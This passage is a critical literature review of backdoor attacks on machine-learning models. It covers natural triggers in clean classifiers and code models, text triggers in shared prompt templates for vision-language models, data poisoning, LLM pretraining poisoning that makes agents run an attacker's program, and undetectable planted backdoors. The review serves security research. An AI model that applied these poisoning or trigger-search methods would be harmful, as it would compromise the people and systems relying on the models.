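They used the road-sign classifiers from one of the programme's contests, whose test set included 108 clean models as well as poisoned ones. For each model, they picked a sign class at random and optimised a patch to make the model consistently misclassify signs of that class. They repeated this from five random starting points and tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background.

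This attack was easier than the one Tao and colleagues describe in two ways. The evaluators could reproduce the process that generated the training images, so they were not limited to a few inputs. The patch could also cause any consistent error, rather than having to produce a class chosen in advance.

Larger background patches worked much better. A patch covering 3.5% of the image worked reliably, even from a different random starting point. At 1.6%, success rates were slightly lower and varied more between models. At 0.4%, the typical success rate was below 20%, though a few attacks on certain models still did well. Small patches on the sign did better on average than small patches in the background, but their success rate never exceeded 80% unless the attack had rediscovered a planted trigger.

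The VGG16 patch covers 0.9% of the image, which is between the two smaller background sizes, so its 93.82% does not clearly contradict these results. VGG16 also wasn't hardened against adversarial examples, as the road-sign models were. Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker can usually find a patch that works often, but that how small it can be depends a good deal on the model.

Clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to attack this way after the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger. This supports the guess that poisoned models have inherent triggers too.

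Among the patches they set aside, the evaluators looked at small on-sign patches that had success rates above 80% on poisoned models and attacked a class for which someone had planted a trigger. In 73% of these cases, the patch made the model assign the sign to the same wrong class as the planted trigger did, and most of the rediscovered patches looked similar to the originals. An attacker who wrongly believes that a model is clean could therefore end up using somebody else's backdoor.

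Reese and colleagues also tried a method that does not need the model's weights. They fine-tuned an image classifier on a collection of more than a million satellite photographs, then compared its error rates on images of the same class taken under different recorded conditions. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate for the rest of the day by 14 standard errors. They chose this window as the most extreme of many they tried, which exaggerates the difference, but chance could hardly produce one this large. The attacker only needs access to the model's answers, but must also have a very large number of labelled images with detailed records.

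### Code models and large language models

The evidence on large language models is much thinner. Reese and colleagues' chapter on "natural trojans" in these models examines attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs each earlier word when producing the next, but does not search for triggers in a clean model. They looked at a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and compared a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with two poisoned versions. The poisoned Gemma models gave more attention to their own trigger words than the clean model did, on sets of five prompts each. They note that very few researchers have studied natural trojans in language models, and leave a similar analysis of them to future work.

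Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest to a prevalence study in *Securing Code Understanding*, which examines models that read or write program code. They assume white-box access and a small set of clean examples, and they search for triggers with a scanner built to find planted backdoors. Their triggers are new names for variables or functions. These are convenient because renaming a variable throughout a program does not change what the program does, so the correct answer stays the same and no human has to check it.

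They tested 44 combinations of model, task and target, and concluded that natural backdoors are prevalent. Triggers worked best on UniXcoder when it was deciding whether code contained a security flaw, with an average success rate of 68%. When two more recent models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, wrote short summaries of code, the averages were 5.4% and 7.1%.

"Prevalent" is too strong a word for these results. Six of the 44 cases concern search rankings and use a different measure. Of the other 38, only three have a success rate above 50%, which is roughly the threshold in Tao and colleagues' definition, since it requires a trigger to work on most of the victim's inputs. All three are in flaw detection, and the models were not very good at that task to begin with. UniXcoder was right 65.6% of the time and CodeBERT 61.3%, on a question with only two possible answers, so neither clearly counts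 as a working model under the functionality condition. Low accuracy can't fully explain the high success rates, however, because a third model, CodeT5, was about as inaccurate and its triggers worked less than 10% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models don't reduce the problem, but their experiment can't really show this. The versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder they used have only 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, and they tested them only on writing summaries, where the older models did not have high rates either (CodeBERT averaged 5.8%). The results more likely mean that flipping a yes-or-no answer is easier than making a model write one particular word. Their comparison with planted triggers agrees with that of Reese and colleagues. Two injected attacks reached nearly 100% on all three flaw-detection models, well above anything the search found in the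 clean ones.

### Models that take both images and text

Vision-language models take an image and a written question or instruction and answer in words, so an attacker can put a trigger in either the image or the text. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches for a string of text that makes such a model give a chosen response whatever the image. In its threat model, the attacker publishes a prompt template containing the string on a prompt-sharing site, and users deliver the trigger when they copy the template.

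The attacker's main resource in this scenario is full knowledge of the model. Zeng and colleagues report success rates more than 30% higher than those of earlier methods on four open models from 2023. They also found that simply running an older search over several images at once did not produce a string that worked reliably on new images. Their own string is universal only across images, because the attacker prepares it for a specific template.

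A trigger in the image seems harder to reuse. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) mostly studies patches made for one image at a time. Making the same patches work on every image was "much more difficult" and took more patches, because the regions the model is sensitive to differ between images. The patch positions also came from averaging over the whole test set, which is far more than a few inputs.

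An attack's success on these models is also easy to overstate, because an answer can go wrong in many ways. *VisInject* (2026), an evaluation of 21 universal images, scores 6,615 pairs of responses on two scales. One measures whether the image disrupted the model's answer, and the other measures whether it inserted the attacker's chosen content. Only the second corresponds to a targeted backdoor. The distinction matters for *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which describes universal changes to images and texts that cause models to match them wrongly, without the attacker choosing the wrong answer. This attacker has a weaker aim but needs much less access, and prepares the changes on a substitute model without seeing the target model or its data.

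## Why clean models respond to triggers, and whether the attacker needs the model itself

An attack prepared on a substitute model works only if the target responds to the same trigger. Tao and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same dataset learn the same spurious features, which could often make them respond to the same triggers. Spurious features are details that happen to occur with a class in the dataset but aren't part of what defines it. If most photographs of ships in a dataset contain a lot of blue, a model can score well by relying partly on the blue, and adding a blue patch to other pictures may then make the model more likely to classify them as ships. In their 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues had already named dataset composition as the main cause of inherent backdoors.

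### Triggers that work on several models

To test this, Tao and colleagues took eight CIFAR-10 classifiers from one public repository. Using 100 images, they searched for triggers that worked on three of the models at once, then tried them on the other five. The three models differed in architecture, the arrangement of their layers and connections. There were two types of trigger, each with a universal and a label-specific version. One type changes a limited number of pixels, and the other changes abstract features such as colour and texture.

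Most of the success rates on the other five models were above 70%. The universal feature trigger did worse on three of them, where it made the model assign about half of the test set to the target class. That is still far above the 10% expected without a trigger, since a tenth of the pictures show the target class.

A trigger that has to work on three architectures at once is more likely to work on a fourth. So the experiment shows that shared triggers exist, but not what proportion of a model's triggers are shared. The choice of classes may also have helped the triggers transfer. In the standard CIFAR-10 numbering, the label-specific triggers made models classify dogs as cats, the two classes that models trained on this dataset most often confuse. A trigger that made models classify trucks as frogs might transfer less well.

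In a second test, they trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training data, and searched for a pixel trigger on each, using the same pair of classes.

| Trigger found on | Success on model A | Success on model B | Success on model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model B | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model C | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

The triggers worked 80.9% to 96.3% of the time on models not used to find them, and all three consisted mostly of blue pixels. This is good evidence that the models had learned something in common. However, two random 80% subsets share about four fifths of their images, so the experiment is close to training on the same dataset three times. Training on two separate halves would have been a harder test, and training on images from a different source would have been harder still.

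### Architecture and training settings

Tao and colleagues also searched for triggers within three families of convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters. Triggers found on two VGG models worked well on other VGG models but much less well outside the family, except for the label-specific pixel trigger, which worked almost everywhere. Results for DenseNet triggers were similar. Both pixel triggers found on ResNet models also worked on some larger models from other families, but had low success rates on the two VGG models with the fewest layers. A model's architecture therefore has some influence on which triggers it responds to.

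The model used to find the trigger matters more when the architectures differ more. A vision transformer divides an image into squares and learns how they relate to each other. A dog-to-cat trigger found on a vision transformer worked 80.40% of the time on that model and 72.40% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. Tao and colleagues attribute this difference to how the triggers look. The transformer's trigger contained features of the target class, while ResNet-50's was a pattern of random-looking pixels.

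If that is right, the dataset hypothesis may not explain both triggers equally well. A trigger that looks like part of a cat should work on any model that has learned to recognise cats, whether or not the dataset contains spurious features. The random-looking pixels seem to exploit something the transformer did not learn from the same data. So the triggers that transfer most widely may, like the half-image triggers, be the least convincing backdoors.

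Finally, they retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one training setting at a time, and tested the four triggers from the first experiment on the retrained models. Reducing the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update) from 256 to 128 or 64 lowered all the success rates by around 20%, though they stayed at roughly 50% or more. Changing the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, noticeably affected the universal pixel trigger. Changing the schedule, which sets how the update size varies during training, affected the universal feature trigger. The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the weight decay made little difference.

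The researchers tested old triggers on the retrained models and did not search for new ones, so these drops do not show that the retrained models were safer. ResNet-18 was also one of the three architectures used to find the triggers, so a retrained copy might well respond to them less than the original did.

These experiments all keep the dataset the same, or nearly so, and change other things. The triggers mostly still work, which suggests that they don't depend on one particular architecture or setting. But the models also share the same ten classes, the same tiny images and broadly the same training method, and any of these might be responsible. Showing that the dataset is the cause would require changing it substantially and seeing whether the triggers change too.

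Triggers that slightly warp the image worked only 31.5% of the time on average on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues say this is because such warping doesn't happen in reality, but that can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary photographs don't contain hidden text either, yet triggers modelled on an attack that hides a string of text as faint noise averaged 95.5%.

### Evidence from other datasets

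The contests described by Reese and colleagues used models trained on many datasets. The evaluators picked out clean models that at least half of the teams' detectors had wrongly judged to be poisoned, since these seemed more likely to contain natural vulnerabilities. In one round, 36 of 252 clean models met this criterion, and half of the 36 were trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Two other rounds showed a similar pattern. Some datasets may produce more triggers than others, but Reese and colleagues point out that the detectors may instead have generalised badly to an unusual dataset. They did not establish that any of the 36 models had triggers.

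Their study of satellite photographs looks more directly for spurious features, which they call dataset shortcuts. For a true class $y$ and a recorded condition $Z$, such as the region, they want to know

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z=z),\,Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z=z'),\,Y=y],$$

where $M$ is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 if it does not. The term $do(Z=z)$ means that somebody sets the condition to $z$ and leaves everything else alone. Nobody can do this to a photograph's region, so they assume that the condition is independent of the true class and of the other conditions. They can then just compare error rates in existing photographs.

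The classifier made fewer errors on military facilities in a band of map zones between about 30 and 60 degrees east than elsewhere, a difference of 15.5 standard errors. Like the hour of day, this band was selected as the most extreme of many. The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because bases there may look different and be easier to recognise. Even if the shortcut is real, an adversary could not exploit it by moving a base to another longitude.

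Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, use "natural" in a different sense. They searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photograph collection, for everyday objects, such as jeans, wheels and chairs, that often appear alongside other things. They then relabelled photographs containing the chosen object as the target class, so a photograph of an umbrella with jeans, for example, would get the target label. When these photographs made up a fifth of the training data, the model assigned Open Images test photographs containing the object to the target class 68% of the time, compared with 0% without the relabelling.

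This is therefore data poisoning, even though nobody edits the images. The trigger was already in the photographs, but the models learned to respond to it from the false labels. The 0% figure also suggests that a common object does not usually act as a trigger for whichever class an attacker chooses. Jeans might still push a clean model towards some other class, but Wenger and colleagues did not search for one.

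For code models, Chen and colleagues conclude that dataset bias can be one cause of natural backdoors and that the training procedure has very little effect. They go further when they define natural triggers as features of the training data that the model has linked to a label. One of their own examples, a five-part variable name that makes a flaw detector label faulty code as safe, fits this definition poorly. One part never occurs in the dataset of about 27,000 code samples used for fine-tuning and testing, and two others occur in fewer than ten samples each. The model can hardly have learned to link those parts to "safe" from that dataset, though it might have learned something about them in pre-training.

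### Flat regions inside the model

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) also say in *Training with More Confidence* that a clean dataset can produce a backdoor when it contains a strong pattern that is associated with one label, and they explain what happens inside the model. Two of them also worked on the 2022 preprint by Tao and colleagues, so their view is not entirely independent.

A fixed patch replaces some of an image's pixels with set values. Suppose an image has only three pixels and the patch sets the third to 0.9. Every patched image lies on the plane where the third value is 0.9. If the model gives the same label everywhere on that plane, the patch is a perfect universal trigger. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a model whose only trigger always works.

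The proof does not explain why a model would give the whole region one label, since even a patch with no effect puts images on a flat region. The proposed explanation involves the functions that networks apply to each neuron's value. These are often made of straight pieces, like $\max(0, v)$, which is flat below zero and slopes upward above it. If a neuron's values nearly always fall on the same piece, the neuron behaves like a simple linear function, and enough such neurons can create a flat region with a single label. Whether training produces such a region depends partly on chance, because many different solutions are about equally accurate.

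They tested the idea with a training method that resets such neurons and discards the training examples that affect them unusually. Across four models trained on clean data, it reduced the average success rate of inherent triggers from 71.5% to 40.8%. When the training data was poisoned, it reduced the average for planted triggers from 93.3% to 1.9%.

So the training procedure can matter quite a lot, even if ordinary settings such as the learning rate do not. We can't tell from this result whether the neurons or the data are responsible, because the method changes both. But inherent triggers survived the method much better than planted ones, so flat regions are probably only part of the reason inherent triggers exist.

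### When a similar model is enough

If triggers transfer, an attacker who cannot read the target's weights can search for a trigger on similar models and use it on the target. Tao and colleagues' first experiment tested its triggers on five models that were not used in the search. The attacker still needs white-box access to some model, but it can be one they trained themselves.

The attacker needs knowledge of the training data, or access to other models trained on it, rather than the model itself. This is easy to get for a public dataset like ImageNet, but would be much harder for a company's private medical scans. We also can't infer from CIFAR-10 results how well a trigger would transfer between two hospitals' datasets. The CIFAR-10 tests don't cover the very common case where a company fine-tunes a public model for new classes, either. The fine-tuned model may not have the attacker's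 target class.

The attacker can also build a substitute by training a smaller model to imitate the target's answers, a method called knowledge distillation. Chen and colleagues distilled GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose weights are not public, into a model with 350 million parameters, then tested triggers found on the small model against the original. They report that natural backdoors can transfer between models through distillation, a shared fine-tuning dataset or a shared architecture. However, most of their triggers for text-generation tasks were weak even on models whose weights they could access, and distillation does not strengthen them.

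### An attacker who can only submit inputs

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) consider an attacker who can only create inputs, submit them through the target's ordinary interface and read the outputs. They assume the attacker cannot interfere with the training, see the model's internal structure or state, or observe what it does when other people use it.

The aim also differs from that of every attack discussed so far. This attacker wants the model to do a second task that its owner never intended. They make the same fixed alteration to each of their own images, submit the altered image, and reinterpret the answer. With a digit classifier, for instance, "4" might mean the letter A and "8" the letter B. The classifier's owner and other users would notice nothing unusual in their own results. Cerreta and Costa suggest that an attacker might do this to use somebody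 else's computing resources for free or to make the owner appear responsible. Their example is a traffic-monitoring system that somebody uses for surveillance of citizens.

This relies on a model containing information that its task does not require. A model trained to detect one thing often learns to recognise other properties of its inputs, which researchers call overlearning. The information could come from the spurious features that Tao and colleagues suspect, or from features that the task does need. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits has to detect loops and strokes, which also appear in letters.

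The first experiment targeted a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy. With the alteration, it correctly distinguished A from B on 96.45% of 2,000 handwritten letters. The task was easy, though, because a handwritten B looks rather like an 8 and an A can look like a 4, so the classifier might separate many of the letters without any alteration. A comparison with unaltered letters would show how much the attack adds.

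The second target was a classifier from Falcons.ai that labels images as "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, meaning sexual or otherwise unsuitable content). Cerreta and Costa used it to sort photographs of faces into two groups, in three tasks with three runs each. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Second task | Accuracy in the three runs | Accuracy when the three runs vote |
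|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Aged up to 25, or older | 64% to 65% | 68% |
| Male or female | 64% to 66% | 69% |

Each run was tested on 500 faces, so even 64% is clearly better than chance, though still poor for a classifier. The attacker in this experiment had 7,000 labelled faces and could probably have trained a better classifier by fine-tuning a free pre-trained model. Saving computation is therefore not a very convincing motive here, though shifting the blame might be.

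It is also unclear whether the experiments stay within the threat model. For one preparatory step, the paper cites a method that calculates gradients, which normally requires the model's weights, and it doesn't explain how an attacker without them could do this. The search also uses the model's confidence scores, although the paper describes the digit classifier as returning only labels. The researchers ran the models on their own computer, where queries cost almost nothing.

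### Whether this is a backdoor

An alteration that made the Falcons.ai model call every face "nsfw" would be a perfect universal trigger by Tao and colleagues' definition, but it would be useless to Cerreta and Costa's attacker, who needs the model's answers to distinguish the two groups. Cerreta and Costa therefore measure accuracy on the second task instead. The human-perception condition hardly matters here either, since nobody but the attacker has to look at the altered images.

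Cerreta and Costa say that any backdoor attack aims at a secondary task. This fits the BadNets network, which classified signs and also detected stickers, but there the sticker detection served to cause a misclassification. Cerreta and Costa's own attack has more in common with adversarial reprogramming, an older technique for making a model perform a new task by altering its inputs. They distinguish the two because reprogramming usually requires more access and does not specifically exploit a model's biases. Those are real differences in method, but both techniques aim to make a model perform a new task, and "reprogramming" describes that aim better than "backdoor". They also use terms inconsistently, calling the attack "triggerless" just after describing the alteration as the trigger.

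### Whether countermeasures exist

Cerreta and Costa conclude that nobody can currently counter such attackers effectively. Elsewhere in the paper they make a much weaker claim, that no countermeasure can completely neutralise the attack. Their evidence supports the weaker claim at best, because they discuss six kinds of defence but tested only something close to one of them, random changes to incoming images.

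In that test, they shifted, blurred, compressed or brightened the altered images before passing them to the classifier. Accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points, so such mild changes probably won't stop an attacker who has already found a good alteration. But the researchers used fixed rather than random changes, and only after the search had finished. Random changes during the search might have made a good alteration harder to find.

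The most promising defence that Cerreta and Costa did not test is limiting or monitoring queries. They estimate that finding one alteration for the Falcons.ai model could take about 26 million queries, many of them similar to one another. At one dollar per thousand images, the search would cost about $26,000. With a limit of 10,000 images a day per account, it would take one account about seven years. They accept that such limits would plausibly make the search much more expensive, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no effective defence exists. An attacker could avoid the limits by searching on a downloaded copy, since Falcons.ai shares its model on Hugging Face with users who request access. But the attacker would then have the weights, so the query-only threat model would no longer apply.

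## What access to training data or the training procedure adds

An attacker who takes part in training can teach the model a new trigger, while one who searches a clean model is limited to triggers it already responds to. Researchers often group training-time attackers together, but the access these attackers are assumed to have varies widely. At one extreme, the attacker contributes a few correctly labelled photographs to a dataset they never see, and at the other, they run the whole training.

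### Changing images and their labels

The simplest kind of data poisoning adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them the target label, as Gu and colleagues did with stop signs that had stickers on them. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read a whole public training set and alter a few examples, but doesn't know which model the victim will train on the data or with what settings.

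The attack on CIFAR-10 altered 20 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.04%, by adding a small patch to each and changing its label. Models trained on this dataset assigned 98.3% of triggered test images from other classes to the target class, averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy was about 94.5%, about the same as without the attack.

With so few images, it matters which ones the attacker picks. When the researchers picked 20 at random, the success rate was 81.2%. Their method picks images that together represent the variety in the dataset, because the model would learn much the same thing from several similar images. The advantage was largest for one target class, where the success rate was about 45% with random images and about 89% with images picked by their method.

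Anyone who looked at one of the 20 images would see that its label was wrong, for example a ship labelled "aeroplane". But someone who checked 1,000 of the 50,000 images at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the 20.

### Keeping the labels plausible

In clean-label poisoning, the altered examples still carry labels that look correct. This makes a backdoor much harder to plant, because the model can learn to label a photograph of a frog "frog" from the frog itself, without learning the trigger.

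In *DFB*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the false label contributes to an attack. They put a BadNets-style patch on 50 CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.1% of the training set. When they also changed the labels, the attack success rate was 93.7%. When they patched only images of the target class and kept the original labels, it was 0.42%, about the same as the 0.43% they list for a model trained without poison.

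Early clean-label attacks got around this by altering the images further, for instance to make their natural features harder to learn. To do that well, the attacker needed training data from every class. One such attack, Label-Consistent, reached 16.3% in the same test with 50 images. Ma and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, so their result may understate its performance.

In *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), the attacker uses a substitute model to compute a faint trigger pattern that strongly suggests the target class, then adds it to a few images of that class. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some loosely related public images, but nothing from the victim's other classes.

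They tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. By poisoning 0.05% of the training set, they made the model assign 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.72% with the same share, even with access to the full training data. That share is 50 images, a tenth of the 500 in the target class.

In Narcissus, as in the search for inherent backdoors, the attacker looks for a pattern that a model already associates with the target class. The poisoning in Narcissus then strengthens that association. Some of the attack's success could therefore come from the pattern itself, so a fair baseline is the same pattern's success on a clean model.

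### Seeing one class, or no training data at all

Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, explain why an attacker might have training data from only one class. A plant classifier might rely on a local supplier for photographs of a species that grows in one region. In face recognition, each user might supply only their own pictures. The supplier knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model, and has to keep the labels correct.

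On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues put an ordinary patch on a tenth of the target class's images, or 1% of the training set. The attack success rate was 45.0% when they chose the images at random and 92.1% when they used a public pre-trained model to choose the least typical ones. Atypical images are harder to recognise as members of their class, so the model relies more on the patch.

They also repeated Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images. It reached 56.2% with randomly chosen images, 89.7% with hard ones and 13.1% with easy ones. The method for designing the trigger was the same each time, so the trigger pattern alone probably accounts for at most about 13 percentage points here, and the training for the rest.

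Success rates on German road signs were much lower than the 92% figure. Adding a patch to a tenth of the target class's images (0.38% of this training set) worked 5.8% of the time with random images and at most 10.9% with selected ones. With a different trigger, spread across the whole image, selecting the images raised the success rate from 48.1% to 57.1%.

Ma and colleagues described an attacker who sees none of the victim's training data, knows the name of only one class, and designs the trigger using pictures from elsewhere. The attack's success rate was 98.8% with 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and 77.8% with 25 on Tiny-ImageNet (0.025% of the training set). This attacker has less information than the one Nguyen and colleagues later described, which they believe is the most constrained in the literature on data poisoning.

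These figures are surprisingly high, and the experiments do not quite match the assumptions. One version of the attack computes a separate pattern for each training image, so it needs those images. The other uses a fixed trigger, but the researchers appear to have added it to images from the dataset itself. The attacker they describe would have to contribute photographs from another source, which might work less well. They also strengthen the trigger when attacking the finished model, which makes it easier for people to notice.

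| What the attacker may do | What the attacker sees | Dataset | Share poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change images and labels | The whole training set | CIFAR-10 | 0.04% | 98.3% |
| Change images, keeping labels plausible | The whole training set | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 16.3% (Label-Consistent) |
| Change images, keeping labels plausible | The target class only | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.05% | 85.8% (Narcissus) |
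| Change images, keeping labels plausible | The target class only | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 92.1% |
| Change images, keeping labels plausible | No training data | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| Run the whole training | Everything | US road signs | No limit | 90.3% (BadNets, stop signs only) |

An attacker who sees the whole training set can do at least as well as one who sees a single class, because they can ignore the other classes and use the same method. The 16.3% is therefore a limit of one older method, and the differences between the table's rows mostly reflect how well each method designs the trigger or chooses the images.

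### Poisoning the pre-training of language models

An outsider can try to poison a language model's pre-training data by publishing text on the web. Researchers used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is so much text that the attack looked impractical.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly and colleagues, challenges this assumption by finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to insert a backdoor at every model size tested. They pre-trained 72 models from scratch, and the main runs trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The backdoor, which made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, did not work with only 100 poisoned documents. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

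The experiments used only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the number needed to backdoor a model could still more than double between the smallest model and the largest. That would hardly change the conclusion, because the amount of training data grew much more.

These results are increases in perplexity, not attack success rates. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is. The researchers compared the perplexity of what the model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200.

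Gibberish is a very simple behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They also taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

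However, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained language model into an assistant. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, an October 2026 follow-up, looks at both questions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. This is more serious than making a model output gibberish, because the attacker can replace the program at any time without touching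 the model.

The backdoor survived the clean post-training with 0.1% of the text poisoned. When the trigger was a kind of file path that might occur naturally on a particular company's computers, the success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in material the agent was reading, the success rate was only 10.5% for the largest model.

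In these rates, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. An 8% chance is still a serious problem for a widely used agent, but the 92.7% isn't comparable with the success rates of attacks on image classifiers.

The poisoned share of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the largest model then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and a run with about 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. Still, 2,500 documents had almost no effect here, while the gibberish backdoor needed only 250. So 250 documents is evidently not enough for every backdoor, but it is unclear whether the trigger, the behaviour or the later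 training was responsible, since all three differed between the two studies.

Hu and colleagues also write that the backdoors in the earlier study survived post-training. This is a mistake, since Souly and colleagues say they did not test this.

### What a dishonest trainer can hide

A contractor who runs the whole training has far more control than someone who only contributes data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor that guarantees approval when an applicant makes small changes to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and secretly sell those changes to applicants. Gu and colleagues had already shown by experiment that an outside trainer can plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and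 colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trainer can plant one that the client cannot find.

Their definition compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one. The honest algorithm returns a classifier $h$ whose answer is always $1$ or $-1$. The dishonest algorithm returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can efficiently turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

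$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. In black-box undetectability, the test can only query the classifier, while in white-box undetectability it has the complete description of the model.

The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor that is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen other people's triggered inputs still can't produce a new one without the key.

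Under this theorem, even a client who reads the weights could not efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The client might still notice that there is a backdoor, since the theorem does not guarantee that the weights hide it.

The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, but for a much narrower class of models, those trained with random Fourier features. This method fixes the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the last. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, then for any data distribution and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the whole model. To trigger it on an input of $d$ numbers, the attacker changes about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of them and moves the input a distance of about $d^{\varepsilon}$.

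For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, that distance is about 10, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues put the distance for naturally occurring adversarial examples at about $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 here. In this setting, a planted backdoor therefore requires a much smaller change to the input than a naturally occurring adversarial example does.

The trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while running the agreed algorithm on the client's own data. A client who checks everything except the random numbers would still miss the backdoor.

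Both theorems have limits. The second does not cover training every layer of a deep network, which is what developers usually do. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, but leave open whether such backdoors could survive ordinary training. The white-box backdoor is also easy to copy, because the attacker adds the same change to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

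No efficient method can catch every backdoor in a classifier, and their conclusion that detection is impossible is true only in this sense. Many planted backdoors are not of the undetectable kind, and the detectors in the contests that Reese and colleagues describe found some of them.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret in the same way

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who only contributes training data cannot plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection when the secret enters training solely through the labels of the poisoned examples.

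Suppose training on 1,000 labelled examples produces a model that can tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and get a model that can tell them apart too. An attacker therefore cannot use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. With an easy rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. With a hard rule, both were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

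The theorem is less reassuring in practice because defenders often have no triggered examples. It concerns only reconstructing the attacker's rule, so it does not help detect a backdoor. It also does not cover training images that the attacker has specially optimised, as in Narcissus.

### What the attacker gains

Access to the training data or training procedure most obviously lets the attacker choose a convenient trigger. For example, the victim's own computer supplies the file-path trigger, so the attacker does not have to deliver anything after training. Clean-label attackers have less freedom if they use a method like Narcissus, which finds the trigger through a search.

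An attacker who can interfere with training can choose a trigger that a clean model doesn't already respond to. The patch in Ma and colleagues' comparison had almost no effect until it appeared in the training data with false labels, and then it worked 93.7% of the time. A poisoner can also train a model to respond to slight warping, which Tao and colleagues found much less effective on clean models than most other triggers.

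With language models, training access can also add behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. An image classifier with a planted backdoor still outputs one of its predefined classes, but the agents that Hu and colleagues trained on clean data never ran the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. Searching for triggers would probably not have made them run it, because a clean model has no information about the address of the attacker's server unless the input contains it.

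A trainer may also be able to plant a backdoor that only they can use. Anyone with a copy of a clean model can look for its inherent triggers, whereas a backdoor of the kind in Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem is useless without the key. Ordinary poisoning doesn't offer this protection, because anyone who sees the trigger work, such as a Post-it note that fools a car, can copy it.

### What it costs

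An attacker has to poison the data before the developer collects it, so this attack doesn't work against a model already in use unless the developer retrains it.

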